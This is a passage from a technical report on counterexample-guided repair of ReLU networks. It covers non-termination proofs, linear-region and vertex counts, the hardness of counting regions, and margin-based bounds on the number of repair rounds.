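This is a weighted distance from the old network, in which t = 1. If M is at least 20, the other 16 parameters never change.

The proof goes round by round. Suppose the other parameters haven't changed so far, so the store holds 1, 2/3, 4/9 and so on down to (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹. Write s for (2/3)ⁿ. Choosing t = s and changing nothing else satisfies all the constraints and gives J = 1 − s. Any alternative that does as well must have t at least as close to 1 as s is. If t is exactly as close, S must be 0 and t must be 2 − s, but the output at the stored input 1 is then −s/2, which violates the constraint.

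That leaves alternatives with t strictly between s and 2 − s. Let d be what such a choice saves on the first term of J, so d = (1 − s) − |t − 1|. With the other parameters unchanged, the output at some stored input falls short of zero by at least d/6:

- If t is larger than 1, the output at x = 1 is t/2 − 1. The shortfall is (2 − t)/2, which is more than d/2.
- If t is at most 1 and no stored input is smaller than t, the output at the smallest stored input is −(3/2)(t − s). Here d = t − s, so the shortfall is 3d/2.
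- If t is at most 1 and some stored inputs are smaller, let x be the largest of them. The next stored input above it is 3x/2, so t ≤ 3x/2, and the output at x is t/2 − x, which is at most −t/6. The shortfall is at least t/6, which is more than d/6.

Changes to the other 16 parameters have to make up this shortfall. As long as S is at most 0.05, changing any one of them moves the output by less than 3 units per unit of change. The output is most sensitive to the input weight of the first neuron, which acts through three second-layer neurons with a combined strength of 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5, or slightly more after small changes. So S has to be at least d/18, which adds at least 20d/18 to J, more than the saving d. An S above 0.05 would add more than 1 to J, which is also too much.

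The best choice is therefore t = s with nothing else changed. The network then equals f_s on the interval, the verifier returns the tip of f_s, and the next round begins with one more stored input. By induction, the loop never stops.

If the proof is right, it settles the case that Boetius and colleagues mark with a question mark in their table, by showing that the loop may never terminate for some objectives J. This holds even with an ordinary ReLU network, a bounded input set, an optimal verifier, exact removal steps and all parameters free. Boetius and colleagues allow any J in their definition of the repair problem, and Goldberger and colleagues used a sum of weight changes as one of their objectives.

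The weighting matters, though. With M = 1, raising the output bias by 1/2 is a full repair with J = 1/2. A removal step never has a higher J than a full repair, because a full repair also satisfies the stored constraints. The second removal step above would have J = 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, so with M = 1 the loop must leave this path by that step. The proof doesn't show whether the loop then eventually stops, and it doesn't cover values of M between 2 and 18.

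The proof also doesn't settle the case of ordinary training losses with all weights free. The squared error on the one training example above then no longer determines the network, since a network that outputs 1/2 everywhere has zero loss and meets the specification. Many networks share this minimum, so how the loop proceeds would depend on which one the solver returned. More training data would rule out some of these networks, but a removal step could still change the network's output between the data points. An example where the loop never stops, with a standard loss and all weights free, would have to rule out all these ways of satisfying the specification.

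### How much regions move during training

The endless loop needs a kink that moves in every round. Researchers have measured how much region boundaries move during ordinary training, but a repair loop starts from an already trained network and may need smaller changes.

In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) trained small networks to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, using 569 cases with 30 measurements each. They drew line segments between cases kept out of training and counted how often a neuron switches on or off along each segment, before and after 300 epochs (passes through the training data). The segments stayed the same, so the counts could change only if the region boundaries moved.

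In a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, a segment between two malignant cases crossed about 46 switches before training, and one between a malignant and a benign case crossed about 71. Training reduced the count by 24.1% between malignant cases and by 22.5% between benign cases, and raised it by 18.6% between cases of different classes. Each of these changes had the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and random starting weights. Between random points unrelated to the data, the count fell by only 4.3%.

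With a third hidden layer, the changes were larger in the later layers:

| Segment between | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% |
| Two benign cases | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% |
| One malignant, one benign | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% |
| Two random points | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% |

A likely reason is that a boundary in a later layer depends on the weights of all earlier layers. The percentages probably understate the movement, since a boundary can move along a segment without changing the count. But all 50 combinations came from one small dataset, so the figures may differ on other datasets.

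The number of regions is a poor sign of whether they have moved. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted the regions of trained networks exactly. With four inputs and one hidden layer of 16 neurons, every network had 2,517 regions, because for one hidden layer the count is the same for all but degenerate weights. With four hidden layers of four neurons each, the count averaged 448, with a standard deviation of 119. A network with one hidden layer can therefore move all its boundaries without changing the count, much as the endless loop keeps exactly two regions.

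Other studies track on/off patterns at fixed data points and find that the patterns settle down. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), about 20% of the on/off states at training inputs flipped from one epoch to the next at first. The share fell below 5% after about three epochs and kept falling. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of states that flip between consecutive batches with the size of the weight updates. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the patterns settled earlier than the weights by an average factor of 3.85.

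The factor varied widely around that average. It was 12 for the language model GPT-2 and 11 for an image transformer, but only 1.05 to 1.23 for three of the four plain fully connected networks. In the fourth, trained on handwritten digits, the patterns settled later than the weights, with a factor of 0.71. The networks in repair experiments are mostly small and fully connected, like these four. The factor also compares two normalised curves, so it doesn't measure how many states were still flipping at the end.

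Pérez-Corral and colleagues also prove that for almost all weights and almost every input, small enough weight changes leave the activation pattern at that input unchanged. This does not make the finite-regions argument work for late rounds, when the weight changes are small, because "almost every" excludes inputs on region boundaries, and worst inputs at kinks lie on those boundaries. How small the changes have to be also depends on the input, and the limit shrinks to zero as the input approaches a boundary.

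In the endless loop, the pattern at any fixed positive input eventually stops changing. At x = 0.1, for example, it stops changing after the sixth removal step, when t drops to 0.088, but the loop keeps finding counterexamples between 0 and 0.1. The patterns on a validation set can therefore be stable even if the loop never stops.

In some settings the regions barely move. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that the density of regions in shallow networks changes little in the "kernel" regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) contrasts this regime with the training it analyses, in which a substantial share of the patterns at training points changes. A repair that minimises the distance from the old weights may look more like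 the kernel regime. That perhaps makes long runs less likely, but it doesn't rule them out, since t moves by less than 1 in total over the infinitely many rounds of the endless loop.

It is less clear where the boundaries move during training. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, trained networks for 20 epochs on images of the digits 0 and 4, shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. The distance from data points to the nearest boundary first grew and then shrank. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) instead describes a late phase of training in which the boundaries move away from the data and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The two findings may come from different stages of training, since 20 epochs is a short run. The number of regions can also grow, and *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) reports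 that it generally rose during training on two small synthetic datasets.

If a specification requires a certain class to have the highest score, g is zero exactly on that class's decision boundary. Kinks that move towards this boundary and gather there would create vertices where g is close to zero, and a small weight change could turn one of them into a new counterexample.

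## How the number of regions and vertices grows with depth

If the allowed weight changes do not move the regions, the repair loop needs at most |C| + 1 verification calls, where C is the set of vertices. This bound is useful only if C is reasonably small. The size of C depends on the number of inputs and neurons and, in the worst case, very strongly on the number of layers.

### One hidden layer

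A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off where its weighted sum of inputs plus bias is zero. With one input this is a point, with two inputs a line, and with d inputs a hyperplane, which is a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, n hyperplanes therefore divide the input space into activation regions.

Let r(n, d) be the largest number of pieces that n hyperplanes can make in d dimensions. The first n − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, because a hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions. Each of these pieces splits one existing region in two, so

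r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1)

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and the recursion then gives

r(n, d) = (n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose d)

For 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lines in a plane, the maximum number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) attributes the formula for this maximum to Thomas Zaslavsky, who showed in 1975 that hyperplanes in general position reach it. General position means roughly that moving the hyperplanes slightly doesn't change the number of regions.

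A layer of 50 neurons with five inputs, like the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, has at most 2,369,936 regions, far fewer than its 2^50 (about 10^15) activation patterns. For a fixed number of inputs d, this maximum grows roughly like n^d/d! in the number of neurons n, so doubling the neurons of a wide layer with five inputs multiplies it by about 32.

The vertices are just as easy to count. In general position any d hyperplanes meet in exactly one point, which gives (n choose d) vertices in the whole space. An input box adds more on its border, because a vertex can also lie on a k-dimensional face of the box where the hyperplanes of k neurons cross. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, 80 edges, and 80, 40 and 10 faces of two, three and four dimensions. Fifty neurons therefore give at most

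32 + 80·50 + 80·1,225 + 40·19,600 + 10·230,300 + 2,118,760 = 5,307,792

vertices. A last-layer repair of such a network could have about five million candidates, which is a long list but one that a computer can store.

### How depth multiplies the pieces

A second layer can cut every region of the first layer again. The tent map shows how fast this can go:

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

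The tent map rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Feeding its output into a second tent map produces a complete tent on each half of the interval, because the second map's input covers every value from 0 to 1 on the first half and the same values in reverse order on the second. Two layers therefore give four linear pieces, three give eight, and L layers give 2^L, with kinks at the multiples of 1/2^L.

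Each layer has two neurons, so 20 layers use 40 neurons and produce 1,048,576 pieces. A single layer with 40 neurons and one input produces at most 41 pieces.

Other constructions get more regions from depth than tent maps do. To the left of 0, both neurons of a tent map's first layer are off, so the output is constant there and no later layer can divide this part of the line. Serra and colleagues avoid such constant regions by using at least three neurons per layer. For one input, they prove that the largest possible number of regions is then exactly the product of (n + 1) over all layers, where n is the number of neurons in the layer. Twenty layers of three neurons can therefore have 4^20 regions, or about 10^12.

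The doubling depends on the weights, though. Halving both output weights of the tent map gives max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1/2), which rises to 1/2 and falls back to 0. This function returns its input for values from 0 to 1/2, so a stack of such layers computes the same function as a single layer and has two pieces at any depth.

### Bounds for deep networks

The number of regions can be bounded from above one layer at a time. On any region of the earlier layers, the next layer's weighted sums are affine in the input, so each neuron cuts the region with at most one hyperplane. A layer of n neurons can therefore divide each region into at most r(n, d) parts, and the bound for the network is the product of these numbers over all layers.

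Serra and colleagues improve this by tracking the dimension of each region's image, the set of values that the layer computes on the region. If only two neurons of a layer are on, the image has at most two dimensions, and every later layer can cut that region only as if the network had two inputs. The dimension cannot increase in later layers, so a narrow early layer limits all the layers after it. If the first layer has one neuron, all later boundaries in the input space are parallel.

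With many inputs, this limit can leave deep networks with fewer regions than shallow ones. For example, with eight neurons and at least eight inputs, a single layer can have 256 regions, one for each activation pattern, but two layers of four neurons have at most 163. Serra and colleagues prove that whenever there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer can have more regions than any stack of equally wide layers with the same total number of neurons. Depth helps most when there are few inputs, which is also when complete verification is most practical.

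Montúfar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the maximum number of regions in 2014 by choosing weights that produce zigzags similar to the tent map. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons per layer, so each layer can use ten neurons per input. Ten neurons can produce a zigzag with ten straight segments, and the five zigzags together divide the input box into 10^5 small boxes, each of which the layer stretches over the full range. Five layers produce 10^25 copies of the full box, and the sixth layer cuts each copy into up to 2,369,936 regions. Serra and colleagues get eleven segments from ten neurons, which raises the bound by a factor of about eleven.

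| Six layers of 50 neurons, five inputs | Number |
|---|---|
| Activation patterns, 2^300 | 2 × 10^90 |
| Upper bound on regions, layer by layer | 1.8 × 10^38 |
| Regions for the best known weights, 2014 construction | 2.4 × 10^31 |
| Regions for the best known weights, 2018 construction | 2.6 × 10^32 |

The upper bound is 2,369,936^6. Tracking the dimension of each region's image doesn't lower it here, because only regions with fewer than five active neurons in some layer would have a lower-dimensional image, and the formula already assigns regions to the patterns with the most active neurons.

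The number of vertices can be larger still. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses Peter McMullen's theorem on how many vertices a polytope with a given number of sides can have. In five dimensions, a region with at most 310 sides (300 neurons and the ten sides of the input box) has at most 93,942 vertices. Multiplying by the bound on regions gives a bound of about 1.7 × 10^43 vertices for an ACAS Xu network. The shared-subdivision lemma therefore guarantees that a last-layer repair of such a network stops, but only within a number of rounds that no computer could finish.

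### Typical counts

These bounds describe worst-case weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied random weights. As Yarbrough and colleagues summarise their result, the expected number of regions grows like m^d/d!, where m is the number of neurons in the whole network and d the number of inputs. Depth does not appear in this formula. The expression is the leading term of Zaslavsky's sum, so a random deep network has as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons, up to a constant factor.

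For 300 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 2 × 10^10, which is 28 orders of magnitude below the layerwise bound. Along a straight line through the input space, the expected number of pieces grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, a result from this work that Zhu and colleagues also report. A random network with 40 neurons and one input would have tens of pieces, while the tent maps have a million.

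Exact counts for small trained networks support this. Gaines and Bi trained networks to separate points from three clusters and listed every region, using 25 combinations of dataset and starting weights for each size. Their averages for five inputs and layers of 16 neurons are close to Zaslavsky's number for one layer with the same total number of neurons:

| Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Regions found, average | One layer with as many neurons | Layerwise upper bound |
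|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 4.7 × 10^7 |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 3.3 × 10^11 |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 2.2 × 10^15 |

At four layers the deep networks even had fewer regions than one wide layer could have. The counts varied by about a fifth between the four-layer networks, so the exact ratios are imprecise, but the upper bound exceeds the counts by a factor of more than 400 million. These were tiny networks on an easy artificial task, and a harder task might push the weights towards more folding.

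The regions were also simple. In the four-layer networks with five inputs, a region had 9.8 sides on average, about as many as a five-dimensional box, which has ten. So the count of 93,942 corners per region is as unrepresentative as the count of regions.

A specification usually covers only part of the input space, which reduces the number of regions further. Zhu and colleagues propagate bounds through the layers to find which neurons can change state within a small ball around a given input. If k neurons can, the ball meets at most 2^k regions, however large the rest of the network is. With twelve such neurons, it meets at most 4,096.

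### Listing the regions

In 2018, Serra and colleagues counted the exact number of regions in digit classifiers with 22 hidden neurons split across two layers. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer program, with a 0/1 variable for the state of each neuron, and used a solver to list every feasible combination. The counts for the trained networks behaved somewhat like the upper bound, in that the effect of moving neurons between layers depended on which layer shrank.

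More recent tools find regions by moving from one to its neighbors. Gaines and Bi start with any input, record its activation pattern, and solve one linear program per neuron to find which neurons form the sides of the region. Flipping the state of one of these neurons gives the pattern of the neighboring region. The search continues until it finds no new patterns.

Hyperlyve, a tool by Yarbrough and colleagues, first lists the regions of the first layer. The second layer then subdivides each of these separately. Because the first-layer regions don't overlap, different processors can handle them without exchanging information. Hyperlyve uses a standard geometry program to find the sides and corners of each region.

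On a processor with 64 cores, and with a limit of one hour per network, Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with the two other tools they knew of that return exact descriptions of the regions, RPM and Relucent:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | Hyperlyve | RPM | Relucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | 5 × 128 | 236 | 4.6 s | 2.7 s | 105.2 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 2 | 1,064 in 7 layers | 280,217 | 77.6 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |
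| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 8.0 s | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s |
| Moon lander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 4.6 s | 3.8 s | 36.5 s |
| Spacecraft rejoining | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |

The ACAS Xu network has 39,835 linear regions. The upper bound on that number is 1.8 × 10^38, and the estimate for random weights is 2 × 10^10. The one-input network has 236 regions, although its architecture allows 129^5, or about 36 billion. A one-layer network with the same 640 neurons could have 641.

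Part of the gap comes from the input domain. Hyperlyve counts only the regions inside a bounded set, and Yarbrough and colleagues don't state how large that set was for each network. The moon lander network has 128 neurons and eight inputs, the same as a house-price network whose regions Gaines and Bi tried to list over the whole input space. They gave up after finding eight million. The two networks learned different tasks, so the domain may not explain all of the difference, but there is no reason to expect a count for one set of inputs to hold for a larger one.

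Enumeration tools can also miss very small regions. Hyperlyve discards a region if the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it is below a tolerance. Gaines and Bi's tool seems to have skipped a region occasionally, since its average count for one layer of 16 neurons was 6,884.87, while the formula gives exactly 6,885. Rounding errors are therefore a concern for a repair that needs a complete list of regions.

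Still, these tools could make last-layer repair practical beyond two-dimensional slices of an ACAS Xu network's input set, which Sotoudeh and Thakur had to limit themselves to. If the 39,835 regions resemble boxes with 32 corners each, they have at most about 1.3 million corners in total, and fewer after removing duplicates. A single linear or quadratic program over these corners could then replace the loop. The program would be large but probably solvable, though Yarbrough and colleagues haven't tried this.

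Hyperlyve, a verifier used in a loop that trains Lyapunov functions, checks every region in the list and returns a counterexample from each faulty one. For an early candidate for the Lorenz system, a standard test problem with three variables, Hyperlyve and two leading verifiers all found a first counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve went on to collect 221 counterexamples in 11.8 seconds total. The retraining step uses gradient descent on a loss, so the finite-candidate lemma doesn't apply. In a loop with an exact removal step, though, adding hundreds of constraints per round could save many rounds.

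### Counting is hard in general

These tools don't succeed on all networks. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions in use. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, so a fast algorithm for counting regions would also give a fast way to count, for instance, the ways to satisfy a logical formula. Counting the pieces into which hyperplanes through the origin cut a space was already known to be hard. They prove their result by building, for each such set of hyperplanes, a network whose regions are exactly those pieces.

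With a second hidden layer, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is positive near every 0/1 input that satisfies the formula and zero everywhere else. If the formula has no solution, the network computes zero everywhere and has a single linear region. Deciding whether the network has more than one region is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution. The same construction shows that it is hard to decide whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function.

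Deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is easy for one hidden layer. Kinks can cancel only between neurons that switch along the same hyperplane, so an algorithm can group the neurons by hyperplane and check whether the slope changes in each group add up to zero. The question is also trivial under the two definitions based on activation patterns, because any nonzero weight in the first layer gives more than one region.

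For deeper networks, Stargalla and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of linear regions even to within an exponential factor, unless common assumptions of complexity theory are false. But for three of the definitions, an algorithm can count the regions with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time.

The differences between definitions have also caused mistakes. Stargalla and colleagues list which definitions 22 papers use and correct errors in three of them. One published counting algorithm, for example, merges pieces into regions that don't match its paper's definition. The upper bound in the 2018 paper by Serra and colleagues covers full-dimensional activation regions, but Stargalla and colleagues note that the paper's counting program also includes flat ones, like the rays and lines in the two-input example of the first section.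 Flat regions add no new vertices to the repair argument, because every point of a flat region also lies on the border of a full-dimensional one.

The upper bounds take only a few multiplications to compute, despite these hardness results. But getting a realistic limit for a particular network requires listing its regions, which will take too long for some networks.

### How many rounds the loop needs

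The number of vertices limits how many counterexamples the loop can ever store. A network made of tent maps shows that the loop can come within one call of this limit. The example is this report's own and is easy to check by hand. Let T^L be the tent map applied L times, and let

f_c(x) = c − T^L(x) − x/10

The output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. Only the output bias c may change, so all regions stay fixed, and J = |c|. The loop starts at c = 0. (Carrying x to the output takes one extra neuron in every layer after the first, so the network has 59 neurons for L = 20.)

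The vertices are the points x = j/2^L for j from 0 to 2^L. The tent maps give 0 when j is even and 1 when j is odd, so c must be at least x/10 at the even vertices and at least 1 + x/10 at the odd ones. The strictest requirement is at the last odd vertex, x = 1 − 1/2^L, so the best repair is c = 1.1 − 0.1/2^L.

An optimal verifier returns that vertex in the first call. The removal step sets c to the right value, and the second call proves the network correct.

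Now suppose that the verifier returns the vertex with the mildest violation. It is still a complete verifier, and all its counterexamples are vertices. For L = 2, the loop runs as follows:

| Round | Counterexample | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 1.025 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1.025 | 1.075 |

Each removal step raises c just enough to satisfy the newest counterexample, so all the stricter vertices remain in violation. Every vertex except x = 0 eventually becomes a counterexample. In general, the loop stores 2^L counterexamples and then needs one more call for the proof. For L = 20, it stores 1,048,576 counterexamples and makes one call fewer than the 1,048,578 the lemma allows.

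A simple scan can be almost as bad as always looking for the mildest violation, which nobody would do because it takes as much work as finding the worst one. If the verifier checks the vertices from left to right and returns the first violation, it goes through all the odd vertices, which makes 524,288 counterexamples for L = 20. On the same network, with the same regions and vertices, scanning from right to left produces two. Picking a violated vertex at random each time produces about 14 on average, because each pick rules out about half of the remaining ones.

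The number of trainable weights is a better guide than the number of vertices to how many counterexamples are necessary. If the removal step minimises a strictly convex J, such as the squared distance from the old weights, under constraints that are linear in the weights, then the number of constraints needed to determine the solution is at most the number of trainable weights. This follows from Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network has five outputs, each with 50 weights and a bias, which makes 255 trainable weights in total. For a last-layer repair without "or" conditions, some set of at most 255 vertices therefore gives the same answer as all the vertices, even if there were 10^43 of them.

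The vertices that determine the repair aren't known in advance, and even an optimal verifier can return others first. Suppose one weight v starts at 0, and the specification requires 10v ≥ 10 at one vertex and v ≥ 5 at another. The violations are 10 and 5, so the optimal verifier returns the first vertex, although v ≥ 5 alone determines the repair. In the tent-map example, only one weight may change, and a single vertex determines the repair. The verifier that returns the smallest violation finds that vertex last, after 1,048,575 others that turn out not to affect c.

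## Stopping without counting regions: margins, tolerances and finite precision

Ordinary retraining moves the vertices of the linear regions, so listing vertices can't bound the number of rounds. With a margin ε, the removal step requires g ≥ ε at every stored input, while the verifier still searches for inputs where g < 0. This gives a bound that doesn't depend on vertices.

### The margin argument

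The argument needs g to be L-Lipschitz in x, with the same L for all the weights the loop visits. This means that, for any of those weights, moving the input by a distance r changes g by at most L·r. Suppose that this holds and that every removal step succeeds.

When the verifier finds a new counterexample x, the current weights give g < 0 at x and g ≥ ε at every stored input. The two values differ by more than ε, so x is more than ε/L from every stored input. Any two counterexamples in the whole run are therefore more than ε/L apart.

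Only finitely many such points fit into a bounded set. Suppose there are n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate. Cut each side of this unit cube into ⌈L/ε⌉ equal parts, where the brackets mean rounding up. The resulting small cubes have sides of at most ε/L, so no two counterexamples can lie in the same one. The loop therefore finds at most

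⌈L/ε⌉ⁿ

counterexamples, and one more verification call proves the network correct. With ordinary straight-line distance the small cubes have to be smaller, and L/ε becomes √n·L/ε.

The proof doesn't use regions or activation patterns, so it holds even if retraining moves every kink. It also works for any counterexample the verifier returns, so an early-exit verifier is enough. Conditions joined by "and" or "or" are covered too, because the minimum or maximum of several L-Lipschitz functions is also L-Lipschitz.

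The bound is usually enormous. With five inputs, L = 10 and ε = 0.01, it is 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ counterexamples, which would take about 30 million years at one per second.

The loop can reach the bound. Take the model θ − x from Proposition 4.5, with x between 0 and 1, J = |θ| and an early-exit verifier. Here L = 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows at most 100 counterexamples. If the verifier always returns a point just above the current θ, each round raises θ by only slightly more than 0.01, and the loop needs all 100. The sequence of counterexamples that made the original loop run forever lasts only eight rounds with this margin. By then θ is 0.41, and the next point in the sequence, 9/22 ≈ 0.409, is no longer a counterexample. The verifier in the proof by Boetius and colleagues then returns x = 1, which ends the loop.

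The margin also stops the endless loop on a bounded input set, with g = |x − t| − t/2 and J = |t − 1|. The slope of g in x is 1 or −1 for every t, so L = 1 and the bound is again 100. A stored input x now requires t ≤ (2/3)(x − 0.01) or t ≥ 2(x + 0.01). Starting from t = 1, successive removal steps give t = 0.66, 0.433, 0.282 and so on. The tenth gives t ≈ −0.0023, and the next verification succeeds. The gaps between successive counterexamples shrink from 0.34 to 0.013 but never fall below 0.01, whereas without a margin they shrink towards zero.

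### Keeping one L for all weights

The first condition can fail even when the margin is large. In an earlier example, a single neuron max(0, wx + b) had to output at least 1, J was the output at x = 0, and the verifier kept returning the point 1/w where the neuron switches on. A margin doesn't stop this run, because the removal step can multiply w by 2 + ε in every round, which satisfies the margin at all stored inputs without raising J. The Lipschitz constant w then grows without bound, so the counterexamples can get closer and closer together.

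The run is possible because J doesn't penalise large weights. If J is the distance from the old weights and some repair has g ≥ ε on the whole input set, a single L exists. Let R be that repair's distance from the old weights. The repair satisfies the stored constraints in every round, so an exact removal step always returns weights within R of the old ones.

Limiting the weights also limits L. Because a ReLU has slope 0 or 1, a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights going into one of its neurons. If J is the sum of the absolute changes, no norm can grow by more than R. The margin argument then proves that the loop stops for any ReLU network on a bounded input set, even when all weights can change. This includes the 17-parameter network on which the loop runs forever without a margin.

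L can be very large because it is a product of the layer norms. If each of the seven weight layers in an ACAS Xu network had norm 3, L would be 2,187. With ε = 0.01, the bound for five inputs scaled to the unit cube would be about 5 × 10²⁶.

A margin can become meaningless when the weights may grow freely. Suppose a specification requires one class to have the highest score. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies g by ten everywhere, so an input with g = 0.001 then meets a margin of 0.01. But L also becomes ten times larger, so the stored input rules out no more of its surroundings than before. The stopping argument therefore depends on the ratio of ε to L.

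### When the removal step fails

The second condition fails if no choice of weights achieves the margin at every stored input. An exact solver detects this and the loop ends, but this proves only that no repair with that margin exists. A repair that satisfies the specification with equality somewhere may still exist.

A margin can rule out valid repairs, as it does for the five-neuron network that computes |x − t| − t/2 for t ≥ 0. The network outputs x for every negative t, so every repair with t ≤ 0 has g = 0 at x = 0 and can't meet any positive margin there. With ε = 0.01, the loop runs as before for nine rounds. The tenth counterexample is x ≈ 0.0065, where any negative t gives an output below 0.01, so the removal step switches to the other family of repairs and chooses t = 2.02. If t could not exceed 1.5, the removal step would have no solution, although t = 0 satisfies the original specification.

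A margin can also make the result slightly worse than the best repair. The returned network satisfies g ≥ 0 everywhere, so its J is at least that of the best repair. Its J is at most that of the best repair with g ≥ ε everywhere, because that repair meets all the stored constraints. A smaller ε raises the bound on the number of rounds, but it brings these two limits on J closer together if the best J changes continuously with ε.

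### Counting weights instead of inputs

The same reasoning works in the space of weights. Suppose that for every input, changing the weights by a distance r changes g by at most K·r. When the verifier finds a counterexample, g is negative there under the current weights and at least ε there under all later weights, so the current weights are more than ε/K away from all later ones. If p weights may change and each stays within an interval of width w, the loop visits at most ⌈wK/ε⌉ᵖ weight settings.

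This bound is smaller than the one from counting inputs when a network has many inputs and few trainable weights. Suppose only the ten output biases of a digit classifier with 784 pixels may change, each within an interval of width 1, and g is the difference between two scores. Then K = 2, and with ε = 0.01 the bound is 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. Counting inputs would give 10²³⁵² for L = 10. For an ACAS Xu network with all 13,305 weights and biases free, counting inputs gives a far smaller bound.

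### Accepting small violations

A tolerance has the same effect as a margin. The removal step requires only g ≥ 0, but the verifier ignores violations of at most δ. Every counterexample then has g < −δ, so it is more than δ/L away from every stored input, and the bound is ⌈L/δ⌉ⁿ. The final network is only guaranteed to satisfy g ≥ −δ. If g ≥ 0 is needed, tightening the specification by δ at the start turns the tolerance into a margin.

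The example with |x − t| − t/2 shows how the two compare:

| Rule | Counterexamples | Bound | Final t |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin, no tolerance | never stops | none | – |
| Margin 0.01 | 10 | 100 | −0.0023 |
| Margin 10⁻⁴ | 22 | 10,000 | −0.00007 |
| Margin 10⁻⁶ | 33 | 1,000,000 | −0.0000005 |
| Tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 22 | 10,000 | 0.00013 |

Making the margin a hundred times smaller multiplies the bound by a hundred but adds only 11 or 12 rounds, because the violation shrinks by a third in each round.

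The tolerance argument also applies to runs without a tolerance. For any δ > 0, the loop can find at most ⌈L/δ⌉ⁿ counterexamples with a violation larger than δ, so in an endless run the violations at the returned inputs shrink to zero. An optimal verifier returns the worst input, so the network gets arbitrarily close to satisfying the specification. With an early-exit verifier, violations at other inputs may not shrink. In Proposition 4.5, the returned violations shrink to zero while the violation at x = 1 stays above 1/2.

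Some verifiers make a margin necessary, such as the one described earlier that always stops because it may return an input where the condition holds by no more than δ. Such an input can already be in the store, so the verifier can return the same point forever. A margin ε larger than δ prevents this and keeps the counterexamples at least (ε − δ)/L apart.

Li and colleagues describe an interface for the verifier α,β-CROWN that accepts only strict output conditions, "less than" or "greater than". The removal step often leaves g at exactly zero at a stored input, which violates g > 0. Any positive margin avoids this, as does verifying g > −δ instead. The tutorial's example code does something similar when it accepts values below 10⁻⁶ in a stability check.

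That check has to allow some slack. A Lyapunov function has to decrease along every path of a system until the system reaches its resting point, where the function can't decrease any further. The condition therefore holds with equality at that point for all weights, so no margin is possible there. For systems in continuous time, Li and colleagues exclude a small neighbourhood of the resting point instead of allowing slack.

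### A published version on a grid

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* proves a version of the margin argument for a loop that trains contraction metrics. A contraction metric is a distance measure under which neighbouring paths of a system move closer together at a guaranteed rate. The contraction condition can be written as an inequality g ≥ 0 that must hold at every state in a bounded set.

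The verifier in that loop evaluates g only on a fixed grid, spaced so that every state is within distance τ of some grid point. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of g that holds for all allowed weights. If g ≥ Lτ at all grid points, then g ≥ 0 everywhere. The removal step uses a margin ε ≥ Lτ, so a stored grid point always passes. Each failed verification therefore adds a new grid point, and the number of rounds is at most the number of grid points.

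The theorem assumes that some allowed metric reaches the margin, that the removal step always finds a metric that reaches it at the stored points, and that the verifier computes exactly. The paper says its own program doesn't meet these assumptions, because it trains with a fixed number of gradient steps. A verifier that rounds cautiously may reject a point that is already stored, so the margin must also exceed the largest rounding error.

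In the experiments, both conditions of the margin argument failed at times. The main test used a system with two state variables and a metric built from polynomials instead of a ReLU network, with 20 random starts per setting:

| Grid points | Margin | Runs that ended with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 121 × 121 | fixed at 0.05 | 1 of 20 |
| 121 × 121 | 1.3 times the current Lτ | 0 of 20 |
| 2001 × 2001 | 1.3 times the current Lτ | 19 of 20 |

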